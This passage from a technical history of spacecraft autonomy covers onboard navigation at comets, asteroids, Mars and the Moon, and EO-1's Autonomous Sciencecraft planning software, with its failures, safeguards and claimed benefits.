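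This is a reasonable way to judge a test flight, but a project manager choosing software for a planetary mission would also have wanted to know how often the software failed. Two short runs, one of which ended in a deadlock, were not enough for a useful estimate. In his 2012 talk *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" that did not lead to more autonomous missions.

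The flight is most convincing as a demonstration of planning. On a slow space computer, the planner turned a few goals into plans that the spacecraft could follow, and it replaced one plan after a failure. Neither of the real faults, a deadlock and a lost message, came from the planner's reasoning, and both can occur in software that does no planning.

The evidence that Remote Agent could recover from failures is weaker. It responded correctly to all four simulated failures, but its developers had chosen them in advance. JPL's announcement of the experiment, *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, said Remote Agent could also recover from some real equipment failures, but none occurred. The two real faults were in software, and Remote Agent repaired neither.

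The flight also did not show that autonomy would save work on Earth. The developers watched Remote Agent around the clock and forecast its actions so that the right specialists would be in mission control.

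## Guidance at comets, asteroids and landings, 1999 to 2026

Two months after Remote Agent's flight, a program called AutoNav had to guide the same spacecraft, Deep Space 1, past an asteroid. AutoNav had earlier supplied the list of asteroids for Remote Agent to photograph. The mission had chosen it before launch as its main means of navigation, so it was more than an experiment. It is separate from the software of the same name that drives Mars rovers.

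Mission teams have let software guide spacecraft more readily than they have let it plan activities. A flyby, an impact or a landing is over before controllers on Earth can respond, so without onboard guidance they would have to fix the course or camera direction hours earlier. The software's decisions are also narrow. It estimates the spacecraft's position relative to a target, then adjusts the course or pointing, and engineers can often compare the estimate with their own beforehand.

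### How far a spacecraft travels while Earth responds

NASA's Deep Impact mission, which struck comet Tempel 1 in July 2005, shows the difficulty of guiding a spacecraft from Earth. According to the University of Maryland, its impactor approached the 6 km wide comet at 10 km per second. The comet was about 134 million km from Earth, so a radio signal took about 7.4 minutes each way.

A picture sent to Earth and a command sent back would together spend about 894 seconds in transit. The impactor would travel 8,900 km in that time, so operators could not have used a picture taken closer to its target than that to steer it, even if they had analysed the picture and worked out a correction instantly.

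Engineers also need time to design a correction. During Deep Space 1's approach to its asteroid, about seven hours passed between a set of pictures and the correction based on them. At Deep Impact's speed, the impactor would travel 252,000 km in that time. From that distance, the comet would have been little more than two pixels wide in the impactor's camera, too small to show which parts were sunlit. The impactor had to hit a sunlit area so that a companion spacecraft could photograph the result. It made its last correction 12.5 minutes before impact, when it was 7,500 km away and the comet was about 80 pixels wide.

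Later corrections can use better pictures but take more fuel. Moving the impact point by 3 km takes a sideways change in speed of about 0.4 metres per second if made two hours before impact, and 4 metres per second if made 12.5 minutes before. Onboard software can make a small correction early and refine it later.

### How Deep Space 1 AutoNav found its way

Navigators on Earth usually locate a distant spacecraft from the travel time and frequency of its radio signal, which takes up antenna time. Deep Space 1's AutoNav system instead used pictures of asteroids, which served as beacons (Bhaskaran, Desai and colleagues, 1998, *Orbit Determination Performance Evaluation of the Deep Space 1 Autonomous Navigation System*). An asteroid's apparent position against the much more distant stars depends on where the spacecraft is, so one picture places the spacecraft somewhere on a line through the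 asteroid. A picture of another asteroid gives a second line, and the spacecraft is where the two cross.

The asteroids were faint and needed long exposures, during which the spacecraft drifted and smeared the image. Riedel, Bhaskaran and colleagues explain in *Autonomous Optical Navigation (AutoNav)* that every object in a picture had nearly the same smeared shape, so the program used the shape of one as a template for locating the others. AutoNav could measure positions to about 0.4 of a pixel. In Deep Space 1's camera, that is an error of roughly 500 km for an asteroid 100 million km away, though combining many pictures reduces it.

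Because the spacecraft moved between pictures, AutoNav had to fit a whole path rather than find a single point. It started with a predicted path and calculated where each asteroid should have appeared. The differences between these positions and the observed ones are called residuals. AutoNav then calculated a correction, *q*, to the spacecraft's starting position and velocity and to its estimates of engine thrust and other small forces:

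*q* = (*P*⁻¹ + *H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹ *H*ᵀ*WY*

Here *Y* is the list of residuals, and *H* describes how much each predicted position would shift if one of the estimated quantities changed slightly. *W* gives reliable measurements more weight, and *P* describes the uncertainty in the starting values. This form of least squares minimizes the weighted sum of the squared residuals, with a penalty for moving far from starting values that were already well known. AutoNav typically used about a month of pictures and repeated the calculation until the corrections became negligible.

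It then projected the path forward to the target and calculated how much the spacecraft would miss by. To reduce the miss, it could change the direction and duration of the ion engine's planned thrusting or calculate a separate correction burn. If a burn required a forbidden orientation, the attitude control software split it into two burns in permitted directions.

Riedel and colleagues describe AutoNav as "fully autonomous only by the invitation of ground controllers". Operators commanded each session of picture-taking, orbit calculation or thrusting and limited its length, while AutoNav worked out the details. As a rule, operators would replace or cancel any burn designed on board that would not at least halve the remaining miss distance. They could apply this rule because radio navigation gave them an independent estimate of the spacecraft's course, whereas there was no independent answer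 against which to judge one of Remote Agent's plans.

From the start, stray light leaked into the camera, and its optics distorted the pictures more than laboratory tests had indicated. The first position estimates were wrong by as much as 10,000 km, which was still accurate enough for cruising between planets. After software updates in February and June 1999, the errors fell to about 250 km in position and 0.2 metres per second in speed. On 14 June the spacecraft carried out its first correction burn designed on board.

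### The missed pictures of Braille

On 13 July the team used the spacecraft to rehearse its encounter with asteroid Braille. Software added an artificial asteroid to real camera pictures, and AutoNav tracked it until 30 seconds before the simulated closest approach, with a position error of less than half a kilometre. Rayman and Varghese (2001), in *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission*, note that the rehearsal included every characteristic of the camera except its response to the real asteroid.

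The real encounter, on 29 July, went differently:

| Time before closest approach | On the spacecraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | AutoNav finds no asteroid in its pictures | Engineers find it with better image processing, about 430 km from its predicted position |
| 33 hours | Carries out a correction burn | Engineers had designed the burn with a copy of AutoNav |
| 17 hours | AutoNav detects Braille for the first time | |
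| 16 hours | A software bug puts the spacecraft into a safe state | Engineers restore normal operation in little more than three hours and recover three pictures |
| 6 hours | Carries out a final correction burn | Engineers had designed it from the three pictures |
| 70 minutes | AutoNav makes its last good measurement of Braille's position | |
| 27 minutes | AutoNav switches to a second detector, which never registers Braille in 23 pictures | |
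| 150 seconds | The first close-up picture narrowly misses Braille | |

Braille was five to ten times dimmer than expected, and the second detector was four to five times less sensitive than designed. The signal was therefore 20 to 50 times weaker than planned, below the fixed brightness threshold that AutoNav used to tell a target from noise. A stray signal, probably from a cosmic ray, crossed the threshold and shifted the camera's aim by a quarter of the detector's view.

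AutoNav had switched from its main detector because engineers expected that detector to fail when a bright object filled many pixels. The other detector could not register an asteroid as dim as Braille. Pictures taken 15 minutes after the flyby showed that Braille was well within the main detector's range.

The spacecraft passed Braille at 28.3 km instead of the intended 15 km. Rayman and Varghese attribute the difference to the interruption, since AutoNav would otherwise have had 16 pictures for the final burn instead of three. The ground-designed burns worked as a fallback, but there was no fallback for pointing the camera in the last half-hour. The charged-particle instruments still collected all their planned data because they did not depend on the camera.

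NASA (1999) at first announced that AutoNav had "skillfully" flown the spacecraft to within about 15 km of Braille. The 15 km figure was the planned distance, and people on Earth had designed both burns in the last two days before the flyby.

### Borrelly from a safer distance

Deep Space 1's next target was comet Borrelly. In November 1999 its star tracker, which determined its orientation from patterns of stars, failed. The spacecraft had no spare, and its managers had always assumed that losing the tracker would end the mission. Instead, the team spent several months writing software that let the science camera replace the tracker. Spaceflight Now's *Deep Space 1 returns stunning images of comet* reports that project officials still had very low expectations for the flyby.

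On 22 September 2001, Deep Space 1 passed within 2,200 km of comet Borrelly, according to the PDS Small Bodies Node, a NASA data archive. Its onboard tracking kept the nucleus in view. Rayman called the encounter "high-risk and flawless" in *The Successful Conclusion of the Deep Space 1 Mission* (2003).

The task was easier at Borrelly than at Braille. Deep Space 1 had passed 28 km from Braille at 15.5 km per second, so the direction to the asteroid changed by as much as 31 degrees per second. At Borrelly the rate was less than half a degree per second. Navigators on Earth had also done more of the work. *Navigation of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft at Borrelly* credits a combination of radio, optical and interferometric measurements for a final accuracy better than 10 km. From 2,200 km away, 10 km is about a quarter of a degree, and the camera's view was 0.7 degrees wide. The ground team's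 estimate alone might therefore have kept Borrelly in view if the onboard tracking had failed.

### Stardust and Deep Impact

Stardust, a NASA mission to collect comet dust, used software derived from Deep Space 1 AutoNav in an even narrower role. Navigators on Earth steered the spacecraft to pass about 237 km from comet Wild 2 in January 2004. The onboard software found the nucleus in each picture, turned a mirror in front of the camera to follow it, and rolled the spacecraft as needed. The team had practised on the asteroid Annefrank in 2002. If the tracking had failed, Stardust would have lost its close-up pictures but still collected dust.

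Deep Impact let the AutoNav software control its impactor's course. The spacecraft released the impactor a day before the collision, about 864,000 km from the comet. For the last two hours, a prepared command sequence took a picture every 15 seconds and provided three opportunities for correction burns. AutoNav used the pictures to calculate the impactor's path and the size and direction of each burn.

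JPL's *A Cyber-Astronaut's Final Moves* (2005) shows where the impactor would have gone without some of these burns. It would have passed to one side of the nucleus with no burns, and below it with only the first. The second burn put it on course to hit, and the third moved the point of impact across the surface. The impactor therefore needed at least two corrections to hit the comet, so making no corrections was not a safe fallback.

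The University of Maryland reports that the impactor could measure directions to better than a millionth of a radian, an error of about 860 metres at the distance of release and less than 10 metres at the last burn. It was harder to choose a point to hit on a lopsided, partly shadowed object that nobody had seen up close.

### Touching an asteroid and backing away

Unlike Deep Impact, a spacecraft descending slowly to a small asteroid can have its software abort the descent and let people try again. The asteroid's gravity is so weak that a short burn can carry the spacecraft back to safety.

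Japan's Hayabusa2 reached the asteroid Ryugu in 2018. Its designers had planned for a landing area about 100 metres across, but Ryugu was covered in boulders, and the team had to aim for a clearing about 6 metres wide. A descent took most of a day, so people on Earth guided most of it by comparing the spacecraft's pictures with a model of the surface and sending corrections. The onboard software steered the final part, using a reflective ball that the spacecraft had dropped near the site on an earlier descent. A flash lit the ball so that the camera could track one bright point instead of a field of dark rocks. Hayabusa2 touched down about 1 metre from its target in February 2019 and about 60 centimetres from another in July.

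Its software also aborted descents. During a rehearsal in September 2018, the laser altimeter stopped getting readings from Ryugu's unusually dark surface at an altitude of about 600 metres, and the spacecraft climbed away by itself. The failed rehearsal delayed the engineers but did not endanger the spacecraft. They adjusted the altimeter's settings, and the spacecraft descended lower on later attempts.

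NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020, matched surface features to its pictures on board. Its team had planned to use a laser altimeter to reach an area 50 metres across. Bennu was rougher than expected, and the usable ground at the chosen site was only about 16 metres across, so the team relied on a backup method called Natural Feature Tracking. Before the descent, engineers made detailed models of selected rocks and craters. During the descent, the software predicted how each feature should look from the spacecraft's estimated position in the current lighting, searched for it in a new picture, and used the difference to correct the estimate.

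Engineers also loaded a hazard map that marked places where the spacecraft might hit a boulder or tip. As OSIRIS-REx descended, its software predicted where it would touch the surface. If that point was in a hazardous area when the spacecraft was 5 metres up, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and retreat. A signal took about 18 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody there could have made this decision in time. The predicted point stayed in the safe area, and the spacecraft touched Bennu within 1 metre of its target.

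People judged every patch of ground on the map in advance, with months to do it, so the software only had to determine which patch lay below. Its choice was easier to test than a new plan from Remote Agent because every possible result was already on the map.

### Choosing between two asteroids

DART, which deliberately hit the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 to change its orbit, could not back away from its target. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits the much larger Didymos. For most of the approach, the pair appeared in DART's camera as a single point of light, so the spacecraft had to start by steering towards Didymos, which it was not meant to hit.

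DART's guidance program, SMART Nav, took control about four hours before impact. It grouped bright pixels into objects and compared their sizes and positions between pictures to separate real objects from noise. It first aimed at Didymos, the larger asteroid. Dimorphos became visible about an hour before impact, and the program switched its aim to it roughly ten minutes later. DART was then about 18,000 km away, traveling at 6.1 km per second. Engineers had chosen Dimorphos as the target years earlier, and the software's job was to identify it.

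DART kept correcting its course until about two and a half minutes before the collision, then stopped so that its thrusters would not blur the last pictures. It struck about 25 metres from the centre of Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. The Planetary Society's *Hera's first close-up images of Didymos and Dimorphos* reports that the crater is visible in pictures the European Space Agency (ESA) released in November 2026.

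DART was only about 11 million km from Earth, so its signals arrived in under 40 seconds. Operators had prepared procedures for stepping in if SMART Nav failed to find its target. These procedures would have been useless at Tempel 1's distance because signals took too long to arrive. If DART missed, the operators planned to retrieve its pictures and save its remaining fuel for a possible later target.

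### Matching a map on the way down to Mars

The Perseverance rover's landing on 18 February 2021 lasted about seven minutes, but a signal from Mars took more than eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the spacecraft had to land without help from Earth. Earlier Mars landers had done the same, but they could not determine their exact position over the surface, so mission planners had to choose large, flat areas where almost any spot was safe. Jezero Crater, where scientists wanted to send Perseverance, has cliffs, boulders and sand dunes.

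While the rover was still on its parachute, about 4 km up, a downward camera began taking pictures. Software compared them with a map made from orbit. It first matched large patches to correct an initial position error of up to about 3 km, then matched many small patches and combined the matches with measurements of the lander's motion. It was designed to locate the lander to an accuracy of 40 metres within about ten seconds.

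A second map rated the danger of each part of the landing area. Once the software had estimated the lander's position, it selected the safest place that the lander could reach with its remaining fuel, up to several hundred metres to the side. Perseverance landed about 5 metres from the selected point. If the matching had failed, the lander would have continued with a position estimated from its motion sensors alone and landed without avoiding mapped hazards. NASA's engineers put the chance of a safe landing at Jezero at 80 to 85 percent without the map and 99 percent with it. The worst likely result of a detected failure was therefore the higher risk of landing without the map. A wrong match that the software accepted would have been worse, because it could have steered the lander towards a hazard.

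### A correct reading rejected over the Moon

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 25 April 2023 because of an error in its estimated altitude. The lander calculated this estimate by combining measurements of its own motion with radar altimeter readings. As it crossed the rim of Atlas crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 km, and the altimeter correctly measured a sudden increase in height.

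The software compared each altimeter reading with the lander's estimated height and rejected any that differed too much. This filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. Over the crater rim, it treated the correct reading as a failure and went on ignoring the altimeter. At the end of the planned descent, the software estimated the lander's altitude as zero, but the lander was about 5 km above the surface. The lander continued descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

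In its report the following month, ispace traced the mistake to a change of landing site. The company had moved the landing to Atlas after a major design review, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach. Radio signals from the Moon take little more than a second to reach Earth, but operators could not have prevented the loss by reacting faster, because their telemetry showed the same wrong altitude.

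Deep Space 1 had lost sight of Braille in a similar way. In both cases engineers set a limit based on what they expected, and the software discarded good data that fell outside it. Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis program, could make the same error by diagnosing a sensor fault when a surprising reading was correct. Such limits are hard to do without because sensors do fail. But a long series of unexpected readings that agree with each other is much stronger evidence that the sensor is working than a single unexpected reading. A filter that resumed using the altimeter after several consistent readings might have saved the lander, though it would also have been more vulnerable to an altimeter stuck at a wrong value.

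### Hera at Didymos

ESA's Hera, launched in October 2024 to study the results of DART's impact, reached the asteroids in late 2026. ESA's *Destination in sight* (2026) reports that Hera's camera first detected them from about 236,500 km, as a single point smaller than a pixel. To slow the spacecraft, ESA planned a 93-minute burn for 15 October and another of about 31 minutes a week later. After the first burn, engineers planned to compare Hera's own sensor data with radio measurements and use the second burn to correct any error (ESA, 2026). Hera first saw the two asteroids as separate objects from 1,280 km away. They were then 197 million km from Earth, according to ESA's *Hera's first view of the separate Didymos and Dimorphos asteroids* (2026), so a signal took about 11 minutes each way.

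ESA's *Finding Hera's way* (2026) describes how people navigated this approach. Specialists from a team of more than 50 worked in shifts of about ten, estimating the orbits of Hera and the asteroids from radio signals and pictures. Preparing one set of commands could take ten hours. The signal's round trip adds only 22 minutes, so the delay that onboard navigation removes is mostly human work.

By November Hera was 25 to 30 km from Didymos and had begun its first close study. ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids* calls its path a rectangular orbit. The gravity there is so weak that a spacecraft moving faster than about 5 centimetres per second escapes, so Hera flies nearly straight legs and changes direction with small burns. ESA's *Dimorphos orbiting Didymos seen from north* reports that each pixel in Hera's pictures covers about 3 metres from an average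 distance of 31.6 km.

The Spanish company GMV, which led the development of Hera's guidance system, announced on 30 November that ESA was already using autonomous navigation. The original plan reserved the fully autonomous mode for the end of the mission. According to GMV, ESA decided to start several months early because of two tests during the journey. In the first, a few days after launch, the system pointed at Earth and navigated by it. In the second, during a flyby of Mars in 2025, the system used the planet as its target and tracked features on the surface.

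This is the builder's account, and it gives no figure for the system's accuracy at Didymos. It describes Hera as carrying out "planned operations", so people still decide where Hera goes and what it studies, while the software keeps it on course and pointed at its targets. As a fallback, mission designers planned legs fast enough to escape the asteroids' gravity and aimed them to one side, so if the software misses a burn, the spacecraft drifts away from them and the team on Earth has time to recover it.

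## Earth Observing-1 and satellites that choose their own targets, 2003 onward

People still choose Hera's targets, but software began to choose some of the targets for Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), where Livingstone 2 later ran as an experiment. NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new cameras. By January 2002 the satellite had met its goals and begun an extended mission, so NASA could take more risks with it.

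The software was the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which a JPL team had first written for another mission, TechSat-21. When that launch became uncertain, the team moved to EO-1 and flew its first test about 18 months later. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that more than 80 percent of the flight code came from the earlier project. Remote Agent's developers had hoped for this kind of reuse.

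### Two pictures of Mount Erebus

The software works in a cycle. The satellite takes an image, a detector classifies it on board, and an interesting result produces a request for another image. The planner fits the request into its plan, and the executive carries the plan out. On 7 May 2004 the cycle went like this:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | The satellite photographs Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica |
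| 13:50 to 14:18 | The software copies part of the image from the data recorder into working memory |
| 14:18 to 14:47 | The heat detector finds increased activity |
| 14:47 to 15:03 | The planner adds a second image of Erebus and drops one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy |
| 15:58 | The satellite sends a summary of the detection to Earth |
| 20:10 | The satellite photographs Erebus again, in daylight |

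The second picture came six and a half hours after the first. Chien and colleagues estimate that the old procedure would have taken 12 to 26 days, because scientists waited one or two weeks for their data and operators usually planned new images 5 to 12 days ahead. They add that operators could rush an urgent request with a lot of extra work. The software therefore made quick follow-up images possible for routine eruptions, while its main benefit for major ones was saving work.

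People had prepared the options beforehand. The flight log in JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists Erebus and Stromboli as the two possible follow-ups for that day's test. The software could not calculate when a target would come into view, so the ground team worked out the times and camera directions for each one and uploaded them as a table.

This limited what scientists could ask for. They wanted, for example, to photograph a volcano on every pass until the eruption ended. But a viewing time predicted two weeks ahead could be off by a couple of seconds, and an image took only eight seconds to record.

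### Detecting heat, water, ice and cloud

The detectors used Hyperion, a camera that records 220 narrow bands of visible and infrared light. Each pixel covers 30 metres of ground. The onboard processor could handle only 12 of the bands, and cloud detection used six. Most of the detectors compared each pixel's brightness in one band, or the ratio between two bands, with a fixed threshold.

The heat detector looked for infrared light from lava, using different rules for day and night. It counted the hot pixels and compared the count with one from an earlier image. The flood detector compared the area of water with a baseline image of the same river, though clouds or heavy smoke could make it fail.

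Another detector, from Arizona State University, sorted pixels into snow, water, ice and land. To follow the freezing and thawing of a lake, the software then calculated a single number:

ice fraction = ice pixels / (ice pixels + water pixels)

Suppose one image of a lake has 9,000 ice pixels and 1,000 water pixels, an ice fraction of 0.9. Two weeks later, a second image has 4,000 ice pixels and 6,000 water pixels, an ice fraction of 0.4. If scientists had set the threshold at 0.5, the second image would count as a thaw and trigger a follow-up. The rule works only when the lake is visible. In March 2004, a test at Lake Mendota in Wisconsin failed to trigger its follow-up because cloud covered the whole image.

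Scientists studied old images to write the first detectors by hand, which took considerable effort. The team later tried support vector machines, which learn from labelled examples to separate categories. In *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) found that these did as well as the hand-written detectors or better.

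The detectors also reduced the amount of data to send. An active volcano typically fills 5 to 30 of the roughly 262,000 pixels in an image. The satellite could cut the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 by sending only those pixels, in a few useful bands.

### Repairing a plan

The planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), uses a method called iterative repair. It starts with a full schedule that may break some constraints. It then picks one violation, called a conflict, changes the schedule to remove it, and repeats this until no conflicts remain. Remote Agent's planner, by contrast, had no usable new plan until its backtracking search finished.

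Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, describe a repair in which new observations overfill the data recorder. With made-up numbers, suppose the recorder holds three images and the satellite can next empty it at 18:00. A detector then requests a picture of a volcano at 17:00. The table shows how many images would be on the recorder after each activity:

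| Activity | Existing plan | With the volcano added | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00, lake image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13:40, glacier image | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15:20, desert image (lowest priority) | 3 | 3 | Moved to Thursday |
| 17:00, volcano image | Not planned | 4 (one too many) | 3 |
| 18:00, send images to Earth and erase them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CASPER predicts the recorder's contents and finds a conflict between 17:00 and 18:00. To resolve it, CASPER can free space earlier, move an image or delete one. No ground station is in view before 18:00, so it cannot free space by sending images sooner. It therefore looks for another time, perhaps on Thursday, when the desert is in view and the recorder has room for the desert image. It moves the image if it finds such a time and deletes it otherwise.

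Moving the image may create a new conflict, perhaps with a turn already planned for Thursday. CASPER would then resolve that conflict, leaving the rest of the schedule unchanged. Iterative repair therefore suits late requests, which usually affect only a small part of a plan.

Iterative repair cannot prove that a problem has no solution, as a complete backtracking search can if given enough time, and it may keep fixing one conflict by causing another. These weaknesses mattered less on EO-1 because the satellite had more requests than it could satisfy, so CASPER could usually get back to a legal plan by dropping an observation. A spacecraft that has to complete a particular manoeuvre cannot resolve a conflict by dropping it.

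### A week's plan in 32 megabytes

EO-1 had two processors, each running at 12 megahertz. The team put its software on the one that controlled the data recorder, so a crash would not stop the satellite's main computer. CASPER, the executive and the detectors shared about 4 million instructions per second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 million on a desktop computer of the time. To keep planning time to tens of minutes, the team gave CASPER a model with only a handful of resources to track.

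Memory was just as tight. A week of operations included about 100 observations, each made up of some 78 smaller activities, such as opening covers and turning the satellite. A detailed plan for the whole week would have needed 224 megabytes of working memory, but CASPER had 32. It therefore kept most of the week as an outline, filled in the details about six hours ahead, and deleted activities once they were over.

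The program also had to shrink. Operators could send only about 300 kilobytes to the satellite each day, so the full 9 megabytes of software would have taken a month. The team compressed the files to 1.5 megabytes, which took about five days to send. Before that, it had removed the parts of CASPER it thought unnecessary, including the ground version's backtracking search.

One of the parts removed from CASPER's flight version handled complicated constraints, and the team soon needed it. In December 2004 mission planners accidentally gave two images the same file number, and the recorder could not store the second. The flight version could not express the rule against this, so the team added the check to a program on the ground.

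### Checks below the planner

The executive uses Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), a commercial package in which engineers write scripts and rules. Before SCL sends a command, it checks that the equipment is in the right state and that there is enough power. The commands then enter the satellite's original flight software in the same way as commands from Earth, and the existing fault protection still applies.

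The team repeated important restrictions at every level, as Chien and colleagues (2005) show for two of the risks:

| Level | Instrument overheats after too long a time on | Sunlight enters an open instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Checks that a switch-off follows each switch-on soon enough | Checks the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans both commands within the time limit | Plans turns only when the covers are closed |
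| SCL | Switches the instrument off after the time limit | Blocks a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down after the time limit | Puts the satellite in a safe state if it points near the Sun with its covers open |

These levels were only partly independent. The team automatically generated many of SCL's checks from CASPER's model, so a mistake in the model could pass through both. Readings also reached SCL too slowly for some urgent commands, so the team left out several checks on those commands. The original flight software was the most independent safeguard because other engineers had written it before the experiment existed.

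A failure on 1 April 2004 shows how the levels worked together. The software was supposed to prepare an image of Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and then run two detectors on it, but a bug in the satellite's clock software caused SCL to report wrongly that the preparation had failed. It was too late for CASPER to remove the first detector from the plan, but SCL blocked the command. The second detector was due an hour later, so CASPER had time to remove it. The test lost its follow-up image because of the false report.

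### From experiment to daily operations

The team gave the software control in steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The cloud detector runs on board |
| May 2003 | SCL issues commands |
| July 2003 | The satellite carries out plans that software made on the ground |
| October 2003 | CASPER plans a camera calibration and a transmission on board |
| January 2004 | CASPER plans and takes its first images |
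| March 2004 | A detector's result leads to a different target for the first time |
| May 2004 | The team completes all 20 required experiments |

The EO-1 team could spread its tests over more than a year, whereas Remote Agent's team had to skip the trial that would have used a plan made on Earth. EO-1 was also in contact with Earth at least five times a day, so operators could usually step in within hours.

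The 20 experiments repeated four tasks five times each: taking an image, sending it to Earth, deciding whether to keep it, and choosing a follow-up. When the team tested the cloud detector, the software only simulated deleting cloudy images, so people could compare its decisions with the pictures.

EO-1's managers then adopted the experiment as the satellite's main operations software. JPL dates this to November 2004 in one place and January 2005 in another. The software then ran around the clock, which its developers had not designed or tested it to do.

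In *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues compare operations before and after automation. Before automation, scientists ranked the requests each week and selected images by hand. A mission planner then scheduled the turns, transmissions and adjustments to the spinning wheels that point the satellite, and resolved any conflicts. Afterward, people still ranked the requests, but ASPEN, the ground version of CASPER, selected the images and scheduled the activities. Operators sent the resulting goals to the satellite, where CASPER worked out the details and made later changes. Another program on the ground still calculated the orbit and the settings for each turn.

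### Problems in flight

By July 2005 the team had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which led to lost images. Errors in the models were the most common cause. The ground test equipment had no real cameras, radio transmitter or data recorder. Engineers simulated these, but the simulations shared some of the models' mistaken assumptions.

In July 2004, for example, SCL did not start a transmission to Earth because the transmitter's voltage reading was wrong. The reading was meaningless until the transmitter was on, so the rule could never be met. Tests had missed the problem because the simulated transmitter always showed the "on" voltage. SCL had not erased the images, since the transmission had not taken place, and operators sent them manually with no loss of data.

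The shared processor caused another problem. On CASPER's first attempt to take an image, in November 2003, the experiment's programs kept the processor so busy that a routine memory check could not run. The satellite's software treated that check as critical, so it restarted the processor in the middle of the recording.

The worst failure JPL describes came from the repair method. In February 2005, two images in the schedule overlapped. While resolving the conflict, CASPER left the satellite in an unusual state that it could not correct. Every later image conflicted with that state, and CASPER resolved each conflict by deleting the image, a valid repair in each case, until the schedule was empty. Operators noticed the problem when no images arrived, and 11 were lost. The team considered adding a program to detect such a state and have CASPER correct it, but decided the change was too large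 and patched the scheduling rules instead.

The patch did not cover every case. In June, another pair of overlapping images led CASPER to open the instrument covers without planning to close them, and it again began deleting images. This time, when SCL received a command to turn the satellite, it detected that the covers were open and closed them before making the turn, which returned the satellite to a normal state.

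CASPER could also respond wrongly to operators' actions. In January 2005, operators made an unscheduled contact and switched on the transmitter themselves. CASPER's next planned contact included switching on the transmitter, which its model allowed only when the transmitter was off, so it deleted the contact. The operators switched the transmitter off soon afterwards, but by then it was too late to restore the contact safely. The problem would have been avoided if CASPER had waited briefly before repairing the plan.

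None of these failures damaged the satellite. A similar loss of contact or a week without images would be more serious on a distant spacecraft, whose operators might not notice for days.

### Science return and cost

The developers' best-known claim is that the software increased the satellite's science return more than a hundredfold. Sherwood and colleagues define science return as the number of events captured per megabyte sent to Earth. In the cases JPL lists, the satellite recorded 97,350 megabytes of images of volcanoes, ice and floods and sent back 837 megabytes, a 116-fold reduction.

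The hundredfold figure measures savings in transmission, not an increase in the number of eruptions discovered. A small map of hot pixels is also less useful than a full image to a scientist who wants to study something else in the scene. EO-1 regularly sent full images to Earth. The saving would matter most on a mission to the outer planets, where transmission is much slower.

JPL also estimated the gain in dollars. Customers paid at least $1,000 per image, or about $2.4 million a year. JPL assumed that the software increased the value of the science tenfold, and so credited it with an extra $21.6 million a year. Nobody paid that extra amount, and the estimate depends entirely on treating a tenfold saving in data as a tenfold increase in value.

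The savings in operations are more convincing. The annual cost of running the mission fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between the 2005 and 2006 budget years. Dan Mandl, who managed the mission and co-wrote several of the project's papers, attributed about half of the reduction to the software. Chien and colleagues say this was instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007. Mandl's estimate does not separate CASPER on the satellite from ASPEN on the ground. ASPEN took over much of the work that people had done by hand, so a mission could probably get part of the same saving without planning on board.

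NASA retired the satellite in 2017. Its years of routine use are much stronger evidence of reliability than Remote Agent's 20 hours.

### Alerts from other sensors

EO-1 also received observation requests from a sensor web, a network in which one instrument's detection prompts another to observe the same place. The Terra and Aqua satellites image most of the Earth several times a day, but each pixel is at least 250 metres across. When they detected a fire or an eruption, software on the ground could request a more detailed image from EO-1. Other alerts came from tilt meters and gas sensors on Kilauea in Hawaii, and from a radar satellite that could detect floods through cloud.

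Scientists set the conditions for requesting an image of each place. A volcanologist might require several confident reports for Kilauea because it is active so often, but accept one doubtful report for a quieter volcano. ASPEN then scheduled the request, and CASPER could still reject it if the satellite had already committed its resources.

By 2006, according to Sherwood and colleagues, the sensor web had led to more than 700 observations, and EO-1's own detectors had triggered follow-ups more than 400 times. The software had taken more than 4,000 images since its trials, so most of its work was scheduling pictures that people had asked for. The sensor web also shows that a satellite near Earth can often react quickly to events detected elsewhere, which a probe at Jupiter could not do.

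### Smaller satellites and neural networks

CASPER flew again on IPEX, the Intelligent Payload Experiment, a cube-shaped satellite about 10 centimetres wide that NASA launched in December 2013. CASPER scheduled when IPEX took pictures and when it ran the onboard programs that analysed them. JPL also adapted EO-1's image analysis for rovers on Mars.

Later satellites could carry much faster chips. In 2020 ESA launched Φ-sat-1, which used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from many examples, to recognise cloudy images so that it didn't have to send them to Earth. EO-1 had detected clouds by applying thresholds to a few spectral bands. With either method, the satellite has already used time and power to take the cloudy image.

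Dynamic Targeting is meant to avoid taking that picture. The satellite looks ahead along its orbit, analyses what it sees and points its camera accordingly on the same pass. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) lists storms, smoke plumes and hot spots as other possible targets. The idea was already in use on GOSAT-2, a Japanese satellite that measures greenhouse gases and has a camera to help its main instrument look between clouds.

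CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite launched in March 2024, used the same camera to look ahead for targets and to photograph them. It had to tilt 50 degrees forward, take a picture, then turn back and photograph the target about 90 seconds later, when it was almost overhead. Turning took much of that time, so the software analysed the first picture during the turn and had to finish within six seconds.

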